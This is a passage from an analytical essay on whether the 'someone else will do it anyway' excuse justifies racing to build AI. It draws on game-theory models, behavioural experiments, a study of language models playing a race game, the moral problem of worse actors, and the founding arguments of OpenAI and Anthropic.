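That does not mean they will pace. To work out what they will do, we need separate values for α and β, so let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh compare always racing with a pacing plan, in which firms that are level on the threshold advance at speed g and a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up.

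| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | More than 10 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 10 down to 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Less than 6.7 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profit that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. If the hazard is below this cutoff, no equilibrium keeps the firms pacing forever, because a firm that races gets at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, since both firms are better off when both race than when both pace. Any case for slowing them down has to rest on harm to other people.

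Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.08, pacing together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing is worth 7.7. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by slowing down. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so it stays at 0.08 while the rival races ahead. The slower firm's profits also stop growing, because the 0.1 a year it gains from its own progress (αg) only offsets the 0.1 it loses from its rival's (β). Slowing down is then worth 1/(0.15 + 0.08), or 4.3, against 7.7 for racing. Both firms may therefore race even when they know that both would prefer to pace.

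The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is what a firm gives up when it *alone* slows down. It matters to a leading firm on the threshold, which can keep both firms safe by pacing until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above the cutoff, that safety is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up, so it will slow down even if its rival never does. Racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same pattern. If players must be either always safe or always reckless, only recklessness is stable while the risk to a reckless player is below about 52 per cent, and only safety is stable above 92 per cent.

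Faster safety research favours pacing, because the firms have less growth to give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.04. But firms that start too far above the threshold won't pause, because their capabilities would stay dangerous until safety research caught up. At a hazard of 0.08 and the original g of 0.5, two level firms will race even under the pacing plan if they start more than 1.14 units above the threshold, a gap that safety research would take about 2.3 years to close. An agreement to slow down may therefore become harder to reach the longer the firms put it off.

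### How much one competitor's restraint achieves

The models differ on premise (2), that the outcome is no better if one abstains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the premise holds, as regards danger, when two firms are evenly matched and one is sure to race. If the other abstains, its rival replaces all the danger it would have created. The premise is false in Roussel's model, where a frontrunner that pauses alone can cut the chance of disaster by more than half, and even a state evenly matched with its rival can cut it from 15 to about 12 per cent.

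The difference comes from the assumed cause of the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from the most advanced AI in existence, so a second equally advanced developer adds no danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and a careful state might win. If every advanced project can have its own accident, a firm that stops also leaves one fewer project that could go wrong, and both models omit this benefit.

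That possibility also affects how careful competitors are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model to cases in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Caution then slows a state as much as it does in Armstrong's model but adds less to its safety. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted.

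### Whether it helps to know more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay secret for L years, until it releases them. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

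With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.06, each firm gets 10 if both pace and 9.1 if both race. A firm that breaks away gets 9.5 if it can hide its progress for one year and 10.3 if it can hide it for three. Breaking away is better than pacing once this lag exceeds about 2.1 years. Secrecy then turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better to race even if it is sure that the other will start out pacing. At a hazard of 0.08, pacing can survive a lag of about 8 years, and at hazards above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms will race even when neither can hide its progress.

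These results are compatible because the first concerns information about rivals' ability and the second concerns information about their actions. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how able their rivals are, then make a single choice that nobody can react to. If the teams are close in ability, each has more reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms already know that they are equally able. Openness lets each firm see what its rival is doing soon enough to respond, and the prospect of that response deters a firm from racing.

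Real disclosures often reveal both how capable a competitor's models are and whether it has kept to an agreed pace. A developer could speed up if it learns that a competitor's unreleased model is nearly as good as its own, but it has one less reason to do so if it also learns that the competitor has kept to the agreement. An evaluator could in principle confirm compliance without publishing how capable the model is.

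Even information about ability is less harmful than Armstrong's headline result suggests. The safest case in his model is one where teams do not know their own capability, and secrecy between companies can't produce that. In practice the choice is between private and public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the comparison between these depends on how reliably a small lead wins the race. They replace the rule that the highest score always wins with a probability:

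chance that side 1 wins = exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. As m grows, the result approaches Armstrong's rule. In their main illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races luck matters more, so two rivals that learn they are close have less to gain by cutting corners. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less in any case.

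Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the missile gap fits this account, in that the United States hurried because it did not know how strong the Soviet Union was. But it kept building missiles after learning that it had overestimated Soviet strength, so ignorance was at most part of the reason.

Information about conduct can also do harm when firms distrust each other deeply. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Two sensible firms might agree to stop on a given date, but each is tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster news shortens the wait for confirmation, which strengthens the temptation. A firm can risk stopping first, relying on a sensible rival to follow, only if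 news is faster still.

Suppose, in the paper's numerical example, that each firm thinks its rival is about 8 per cent likely to be sensible. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes, on average, more than about 2.3 years or less than about 0.6 years to arrive. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. This harmful middle range disappears once each firm thinks the other is more than about 12 per cent likely to be sensible, so it is a reason for caution about partial transparency between firms that deeply distrust each other, not a general argument for secrecy.

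### What the models leave out

None of the three main models allows a new competitor to enter when an existing one withdraws, so they cannot be used to test premise (1), the replacement claim. Armstrong's formulas compare races with different numbers of teams but do not explain why a team would join or leave. In all three models, followers also make progress without copying the leader, so the models understate the effect of a leader's restraint in races where followers do copy.

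These models also treat safety too simply. In Armstrong's and Roussel's models, a developer gets complete safety just by accepting a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety research advances at speed g whatever the firms do. But g could rise if the firms moved staff and computers from capabilities to safety, and it would fall when the firms slowed down if safety researchers need advanced AI to work on. When Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy, they also assume that an unreleased AI model poses no danger, although they cite an assessment by the evaluation group METR of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

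People outside the race have no say in any of these models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. Since firms don't bear most of those losses, the hazard probably has to be much higher for them to prefer pacing than for the public to want them to slow down. Governments may weigh disaster more heavily, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may not pursue its country's long-term interest.

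Finally, the competitors in all three models agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree. Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms puts the hazard at 0.03 and the other at 0.08. The first thinks racing is worth 12.5 and pacing 10, so it races. The second would much prefer that both pace, but if it slowed down alone, it would lose nearly half the value of racing and leave the danger unchanged. The first firm's optimism is therefore enough to start the race, even if the second is right about the danger.

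## Experiments on replaceable people and competing developers

Mathematical models of a race rest on assumptions about how competitors weigh danger against advantage. Experiments can show how people behave when someone else may do the same harm. They are also a clearer test of the "someone else will" excuse than a parliamentary debate, because the experimenters know whether a refusal would have changed the outcome.

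### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mouse would be gassed if they took the money, and before choosing they watched a video of how this was done. Of these, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 sat in groups of eight and decided at the same time about eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person in the group did, all eight mice died.

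Among those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, even though each group member might be causing eight deaths instead of one. If groups made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 25, so this is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence.

Every group lost all its mice. The rule was that one member choosing the money was enough to kill them all. If people in groups had behaved exactly as they did alone, each would have refused the money 54 per cent of the time, and all eight would have refused less than 1 per cent of the time. Nearly all the extra deaths therefore came from the rule rather than from people behaving more selfishly in groups.

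Falk and colleagues also asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven had all refused the money, which is the chance of being pivotal. Someone who puts this chance at 10 per cent and cares only about results should refuse €10 only if the eight mice are worth more than €100 to her. Consistent with this reasoning, people who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, with a rank correlation of −0.54. From this pattern, Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 per cent would have taken it if each had been sure that all eight mice depended on their choice.

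That estimate is valid only if people's concern for mice is unrelated to how they expect others to act. But selfish people may expect others to be selfish too, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody used the replacement excuse.

### When the money for charity has already gone

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or give it up so that the charity received €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave up their money, and nothing otherwise. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups, and no group produced a donation. The gap was larger than with the mice and is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004).

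Falk and colleagues then ran a second round that participants had not expected. People who decided alone behaved almost exactly as before. Before deciding again, group members learned that somebody in their group had destroyed the donation, and the share of them who kept the money rose to 70.8 per cent.

In a third version, 240 people decided one after another, each knowing what earlier members of their group had done. While the donation was still intact, about 32 per cent kept the money in the first round. Once somebody had destroyed it, and keeping the money could do no further harm, about 95 per cent did. Most people, then, behave as premise (3) permits, by counting only the difference their own choice makes. But in the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of those who were certain that they could not save the mice still turned down the money.

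The charity experiment gives little support to the suspicion that people exaggerate how replaceable they are in order to excuse themselves. Given how people chose, a group member had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being pivotal in the first round, and nearly everyone overestimated it. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 people with no stake in the outcome to make the same estimate, and on average their answers were much the same as those of the people deciding. However, participants had only €10 at stake, which gave them far less reason to deceive themselves than a company has when it could lose a large contract.

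### Markets in which another trader steps in

These experiments do not test replacement in the strict sense. Refusing the money did not cause anyone else to take it, so the deaths of the mice were overdetermined, like the death of the man shot by Parfit's two gunmen. A closer test needs a substitute who acts *because* someone else has refused.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), built markets with replaceable traders. Each trade earned the buyer and seller a profit but cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Profits shrank as the total number of trades grew, so the last trades earned almost nothing but still cancelled donations. The experiment used three versions of the market, which differed in how much each person could trade.

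| Each trader could trade | Could one trader's refusal reduce the total? | Share who tried to trade for tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Yes | 16% |
| Three units, in a market scaled up to match | Yes, to a similar extent | 32% |
| Enough to serve the whole market | No | 83% |

In the third market, the volume of trade was statistically indistinguishable from that expected of completely selfish traders. Being able to trade several units was not enough to cause this, since traders in the second market could do so too and showed much more restraint.

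Earlier research had left it unclear whether markets make people behave worse. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported that 75.9 per cent of people in a market would let a mouse die for money, compared with 45.9 per cent of those who decided alone. But they had compared repeated decisions in the market with a single decision outside it. When other researchers had both groups decide repeatedly, the difference disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had a comparison group make individual decisions as many times as the traders traded.

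A few unscrupulous traders could not explain Ziegler and colleagues' result, because 83 per cent of participants tried to trade. When anyone can serve the whole market, a few such traders can do all the business, however scrupulous the rest are. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everybody. But trade was just as heavy when Ziegler and colleagues put together markets of people who had all shown close to average scruples beforehand, and told them so.

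Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether believing they were replaceable led traders to trade more. Traders thought they were easier to replace in the third market than in the second, and those who thought they were easier to replace traded more. This correlation has the same weakness as the one in the mouse experiment, so they showed some traders selected results from earlier sessions. Those traders came to expect more trading by others and traded more themselves. Because the experimenters changed the expectation, this is much better evidence that believing "someone else will" leads people to take part.

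### When a social norm holds people back

The traders did not think they were behaving well. In a separate question, 841 of 1,022 participants called it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. People judged trading a little less harshly than the same choice made alone, but about equally harshly in all three markets. So people in the third market broke the same norm more often.

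By contrast, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found in another experiment that the replacement excuse had only a limited effect, largely because a social norm against the selfish choice kept people from using it. People in Ziegler's third market also recognised a norm, but they ignored it.

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to explain the discrepancy. They analysed how 2,369 people in Germany chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris, with emissions of 180 kg of carbon dioxide, and a €110 train, with 24 kg. The other two concerned apples and cotton shirts. One group saw only the products. A second also read neutral facts, for instance that both the plane and the train still had seats and would run in any case. A third read the same facts and a replacement excuse, that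 someone else might take the flight if they didn't. The fourth read a "waste excuse" instead, that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it.

Both excuses led people to choose the cheaper, dirtier products more often, and the waste excuse had the larger effect. The excuses differ on whether someone else will take your seat if you don't, but in both cases the plane will fly anyway. Under the waste excuse, refusing also means the seat goes to waste, so its larger effect is not surprising.

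Danzer and Holzmann carried out one choice for each of a randomly selected fifth of respondents. If the respondent had chosen the flight, they received €25, the difference in price. If they had chosen the train, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kg. No other passenger could have offset that cut, so the replacement excuse did not apply to the real consequences of the choice. Respondents may have forgotten about the donation and answered as if they were buying a ticket, or an excuse may influence people even when it is false.

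Two of their other findings could help reconcile the earlier experiments. Respondents who read an excuse thought selfish choices were more common. A norm has two parts, what people think is right and what they think others do, and Ziegler and colleagues measured only the first when they asked what was appropriate. Traders who saw others trading round after round may have still believed that trading was wrong but concluded that hardly anyone acted on that belief. The charity experiment fits this account, since people became more selfish after learning what their group had done, while those who decided alone did not.

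The excuses also lowered what economists call moral costs. Danzer and Holzmann measured these costs by making the flight cheaper in steps of €10 and recording when each person switched to it. Someone who switches only when the flight is €50 cheaper gives up more money to avoid the emissions than someone who switches at €20. Ziegler and colleagues had assumed that an excuse leaves moral costs unchanged. If an excuse lowers them, a trader could sincerely call a trade inappropriate and still feel less bad about making it.

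Neither explanation is established. Danzer and Holzmann also found that excuses changed how acceptable people thought the selfish choices were, whereas in Ziegler's markets that judgement did not depend on how replaceable the traders were. Reading one sentence before choosing apples is also very different from competing for profits.

### How observers judge a replaceable person

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked whether observers hold people less responsible if someone else could have taken their place. In their first experiment, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. One of each helps, and the ship gets built. Fifty participants saw how many other carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors had been available, from none to three, and rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100.

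The model first calculates the chance that somebody else would have stepped in. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for the chance that at least one of several rivals acts, except that each possible replacement may have a different probability of being available. The first possible replacement therefore matters most and each further one matters less, and the ratings followed this pattern closely. A helper whom nobody could have replaced was rated about 88 for responsibility. The fitted model predicts a rating of about 60, roughly two thirds as much, for a helper whose replacement was certain.

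People also disagreed about whether replaceability should count at all. The model best fit the ratings of 32 of the 50 participants. The other 18 participants' ratings better fit the view that all three helpers were equally responsible because the ship needed all three.

Having more replacements also meant having a bigger group, so participants might have been reacting to its size. In a second experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg therefore also varied how busy the possible replacements were. Participants took this into account, which suggests that they were imagining whether someone else would have done the job.

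These ratings measure credit, however, because the ship always gets built. They may not carry over to blame for a harm, where observers also care about intent. Another fifty participants rated interchangeable gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and replaceability lowered the ratings of gears even more, from about 86 to 44. People don't blame gears, so participants were probably judging how much each part mattered to the result. An observer could agree that an engineer mattered little to a weapons project and still think badly of him for joining it.

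In a company, the excuse may protect junior staff more than those who give the orders. Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held whoever made a decision more responsible than whoever carried it out. They suggest this may be because a decision-maker can usually find someone else to carry it out.

The experiments also lack much of what would restrain a company. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes so that nobody else would know their choices, whereas the head of an AI company makes many decisions in public and may have to defend them to employees or a court. But refusing costs a company far more than €10. These pressures work in opposite directions, so neither the gap of 13 percentage points between groups and individuals nor the 83 per cent in Ziegler's third market is an estimate of how companies would behave. The experiments better support the narrower claim that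 people become more willing to do harm when they come to believe others will do it anyway.

### A race played for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on a game in which pairs of people, recruited online, each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

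| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

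The experimenters set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs. The expected earnings in the table below are for a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules. The last column shows the choices people made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
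| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher levels, both players would have done far better by staying safe together, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe choices either. The experimenters added the 10 per cent level later, and people took somewhat more risks there than at the other two.

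After these predictions failed, the experimenters looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. If a player has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option next, her chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 50 to about 65 per cent when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, which also makes unsafe choices follow one another. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for these differences, her chance rises only to about 57 per cent, and the increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

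The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The true effect of falling behind may be stronger than these figures suggest. Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to be in front, which would partly hide any tendency to become reckless when behind.

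If players do respond to each other in this way, the claim "they will race whatever I do" is false of many of them, and an unsafe move makes a rival more likely to make one too. But the experimenters warn that their figures show associations and do not isolate the effect of one player's move on the next.

They recommend that policy should reduce competitive pressure. This may be good advice, but the experiment did not test it, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. The game also differs from a real race because a setback cost only the winner, whereas an accident with advanced AI could harm millions of people who had no part in building it. People who gamble with their own £2 might be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful because others would bear the danger. The players also could not negotiate, had no regulator, and had two minutes for each decision.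 Companies and governments have months, which they can use to check what a rival is doing.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven large language models play the same game against copies of themselves. People had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time.

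GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the previous moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. That is close to what the payoffs favour, whereas people barely distinguished between 60 and 90 per cent.

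Each model also varied much less from one race to the next than people did from one another. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, human players appeared in all eleven. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two, and in both patterns each side began with a safe move. Simulating every company with the same model would therefore leave out the differences between competitors, which matter because a single reckless competitor may be enough to change what the others do.

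Pham and colleagues ran races of three to five players with two of the models. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead, which is the pattern the human experiment was meant to show. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play in either model. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

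When the researchers changed their description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-taking, the models' share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. A researcher who used these models to forecast how real executives would behave could therefore change the forecast from careful to reckless by rewriting a sentence of the instructions.

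It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. When they changed only the story around the rules, its share of unsafe choices varied from zero to about a third. The seven newer models may well understand the game better, but the researchers did not run the same test on them, so their safe choices could reflect the wording of the task as much as any judgement about the risk.

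## "Better us than someone worse"

The traders who could each serve a whole market did the same harm as anyone who might have replaced them. But people who take part in something harmful often say they do less harm than their replacements would. Boris Johnson made this claim about British arms, and AI companies have made it about themselves. If they are right, taking part improves the outcome and needs no excuse.

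If a substitute is 80 per cent likely to step in and would do twice as much harm, then by the earlier formula, M − qS, abstaining makes things worse on average. Anyone who accepts premise (3), that only the difference one makes counts, then has a positive reason to take part.

### George and the laboratory

The best-known example is Bernard Williams's story of George, published in 1973 alongside his story of the traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a family to feed and few other prospects. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons has a job for him. He opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would pursue the research with far more zeal.

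Glover's scientist had an equally good substitute, so his refusal did not make the victims worse off, whereas George's refusal might lead to deaths. Williams nevertheless thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against the commitments he had built his life around. Williams used "integrity" to mean living by such commitments, and he complained that utilitarians leave no room for it.

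Williams did not think that integrity always overrides consequences, however. MacAskill points out that Williams thought the utilitarian answer was probably right in the traveller's case and objected only that utilitarians reach it too easily. The traveller knows that nineteen people in front of him will die if he refuses, whereas George can only guess how much faster his rival would work and whether anyone would ever use the result.

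Integrity can also count in favour of taking the job. George is committed to his family, and perhaps to a world with fewer chemical weapons, which he might serve better by working slowly in the laboratory than by refusing the job. MacAskill makes a similar point about a climate campaigner who hates the idea of working for an oil company because she believes that people who work there damage the climate. If her working there would not damage it, he argues, integrity requires her to revise her dislike. This argument works if her concern is the climate itself. But George may be committed to never making such weapons *himself*, in which case he has made no factual mistake.

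### Schindler and the wheat trader

MacAskill argues that it is often better to take a well-paid but "morally controversial" job and give much of the money away than to take a harmless job that pays less. He excludes "reprehensible" jobs, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. In his example, an engineer at a petrochemical company harms nobody if her replacement would have produced as much carbon dioxide, and her donations benefit the people who receive them. He thinks the world's poorest people would all ask her to take the job if they were well informed.

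A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case, because she would make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. If she does less harm overall than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm, since saving 101 people would not justify a bombing raid that killed 100 others.

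MacAskill's main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. Anyone who holds that working for an immoral organisation is always wrong has to explain why Schindler was right to do it. MacAskill also cites Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx by working for a capitalist firm he detested.

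We know how Schindler's story ended, but a graduate who takes a controversial job has to predict how she will behave after ten years among colleagues who don't share her aims. MacAskill recognises that she may burn out, or adopt their values and keep the money. He suggests that she announce her plan publicly, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or bind herself legally to give. He treats the danger as weakness of will, and so not as an objection to the career itself. But it does matter when she is deciding whether to start, because M in the formula has to be the harm she will actually do, which may be more than she now intends.

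### The moral problem of worse actors

Philosophers call George's predicament the moral problem of worse actors. An agent is considering something that would normally be wrong, and only one agent can do it. If the first abstains, a worse agent will do the same thing with much worse results. Companies face the problem too. In the early 2000s human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to leave Sudan, where oil revenue was paying for the government's war against rebels in the south. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company that was less open to such pressure, and the Canadian government lost some of its influence over Sudan.

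Simple answers to the problem have unpleasant implications. If other people's behaviour never matters, George should refuse even if his rival would develop a weapon that killed hundreds of millions. If only results matter, an officer *must* lead a massacre of 1,000 villagers when his deputy would otherwise kill the same 1,000 and break one more person's finger. On a middle view, a large enough difference can make the act permissible, or even a duty, but the act remains objectionable. Whoever does it then takes on further duties:

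- to do it reluctantly and rarely, which George would fail to do if he chased promotions and moved to an even worse laboratory;
- to say publicly that it is bad, so that others can hold him to that later;
- to do it with as little harm as possible, and to work for rules that would stop the worse actors too;
- to compensate the people it harms.

The third duty is a test of a seller's sincerity. A seller that is truly worried about worse sellers should welcome an embargo that binds every seller. If it lobbies against one, it probably has another reason for selling.

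A respectable version of the excuse could encourage people who only want the money. The German shoppers described earlier chose the dirtier product more often after reading a one-sentence excuse. So even if people who only want the money already use the excuse, making it respectable could encourage them further, despite the duties attached to it.

The condition that only one agent can act also matters more than it may seem, because it holds for George's job and Talisman's stake but not for a new AI company, which doesn't displace anyone.

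### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and said they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of documents mostly from the two men's later lawsuit, reproduces the message.

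Altman didn't say what was wrong with Google. Musk was more explicit the following February, when he wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's laboratory DeepMind won. The claim that OpenAI would be safer rested mainly on how its founders meant to organise it. Altman suggested that five people should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

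OpenAI competed hard from its first day. On 11 December 2015, the day it was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Ten weeks later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. He wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", the same worst-case reasoning that had misled American officials about Soviet missile defences.

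Competition for staff can affect a rival in two ways. Each researcher OpenAI hired from Google left Google with one fewer, which is a kind of replacement. But each hire also gave Google a reason to pay more and move faster.

### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its AI model Claude should behave, acknowledges that the company is building what it considers one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

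Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had given a second reason. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need such models to study both. This argument could justify frontier research even if every developer were equally careful, provided that researchers couldn't do the work just as well with somebody else's models.

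The company admitted in the same essay that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that it generally did not publish work on making AI more capable, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said that if safety proved almost unsolvable, it would gather the evidence, raise the alarm, and try to turn the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI.

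In his note *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive because it barely mentions incentives. He argues that founders, investors and employees would all gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist needs a proper defence. He also asks why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety research. The 2026 document answers part of this by describing commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. But that is also a reason to expect the pressure Matuschak describes, since a company that needs to sell its models to be influential can't easily let its rivals' models become much better.

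### When entry lowers the risk

To show that its entry makes the world safer, a new developer needs four claims:

- Somebody will build the dangerous technology whether or not it enters.
- It is more careful than the developers already there.
- It will stay more careful once it has to compete.
- Its entry will not make the others faster or more careless.

An example shows how they fit together. Suppose that one existing developer is certain to build a powerful AI, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A newcomer would have a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and its own AI would carry a risk of only 5 per cent. These figures are invented. If the rival's risk stays at 10 per cent, entry lowers the total to:

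0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%

But suppose that the rival, with a competitor behind it, skips some of its tests and its risk rises to 15 per cent. The total is then 12 per cent, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. In general, let r₀ be the rival's risk without entry and r₁ its risk with entry. Let e be the newcomer's own risk and p its chance of finishing first. Entry lowers the total if:

r₁ < (r₀ − pe)/(1 − p)

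Here that is 8.5/0.7, or about 12.1 per cent. So the newcomer can be twice as safe as its rival and still do harm overall if it makes the rival about a fifth more dangerous. The margin is narrow because the rival still finishes first 70 per cent of the time.

Changing the other assumptions makes it narrower.

| Assumptions | Entry lowers the total only if the rival's risk stays below |
|---|---|
| As above | 12.1% |
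| Competition raises the newcomer's own risk to 8% | 10.9% |
| The newcomer has only a 10% chance of finishing first | 10.6% |
| Without entry, there is only an 80% chance that the rival builds the AI | 9.3% |
| An 80% chance without entry, and a newcomer's risk of 8% | 8.0% |

In the last two rows, somebody is certain to build the AI once the newcomer enters. Entry then helps only if it makes the rival safer.

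Anthropic hopes to do roughly this, reducing its rivals' risk through research, policy and norms. If its presence cut a rival's risk from 10 to 7 per cent, it would lower the total risk even if it had no chance of finishing first. A newcomer's effect on its rivals can therefore matter more than how careful it is itself.

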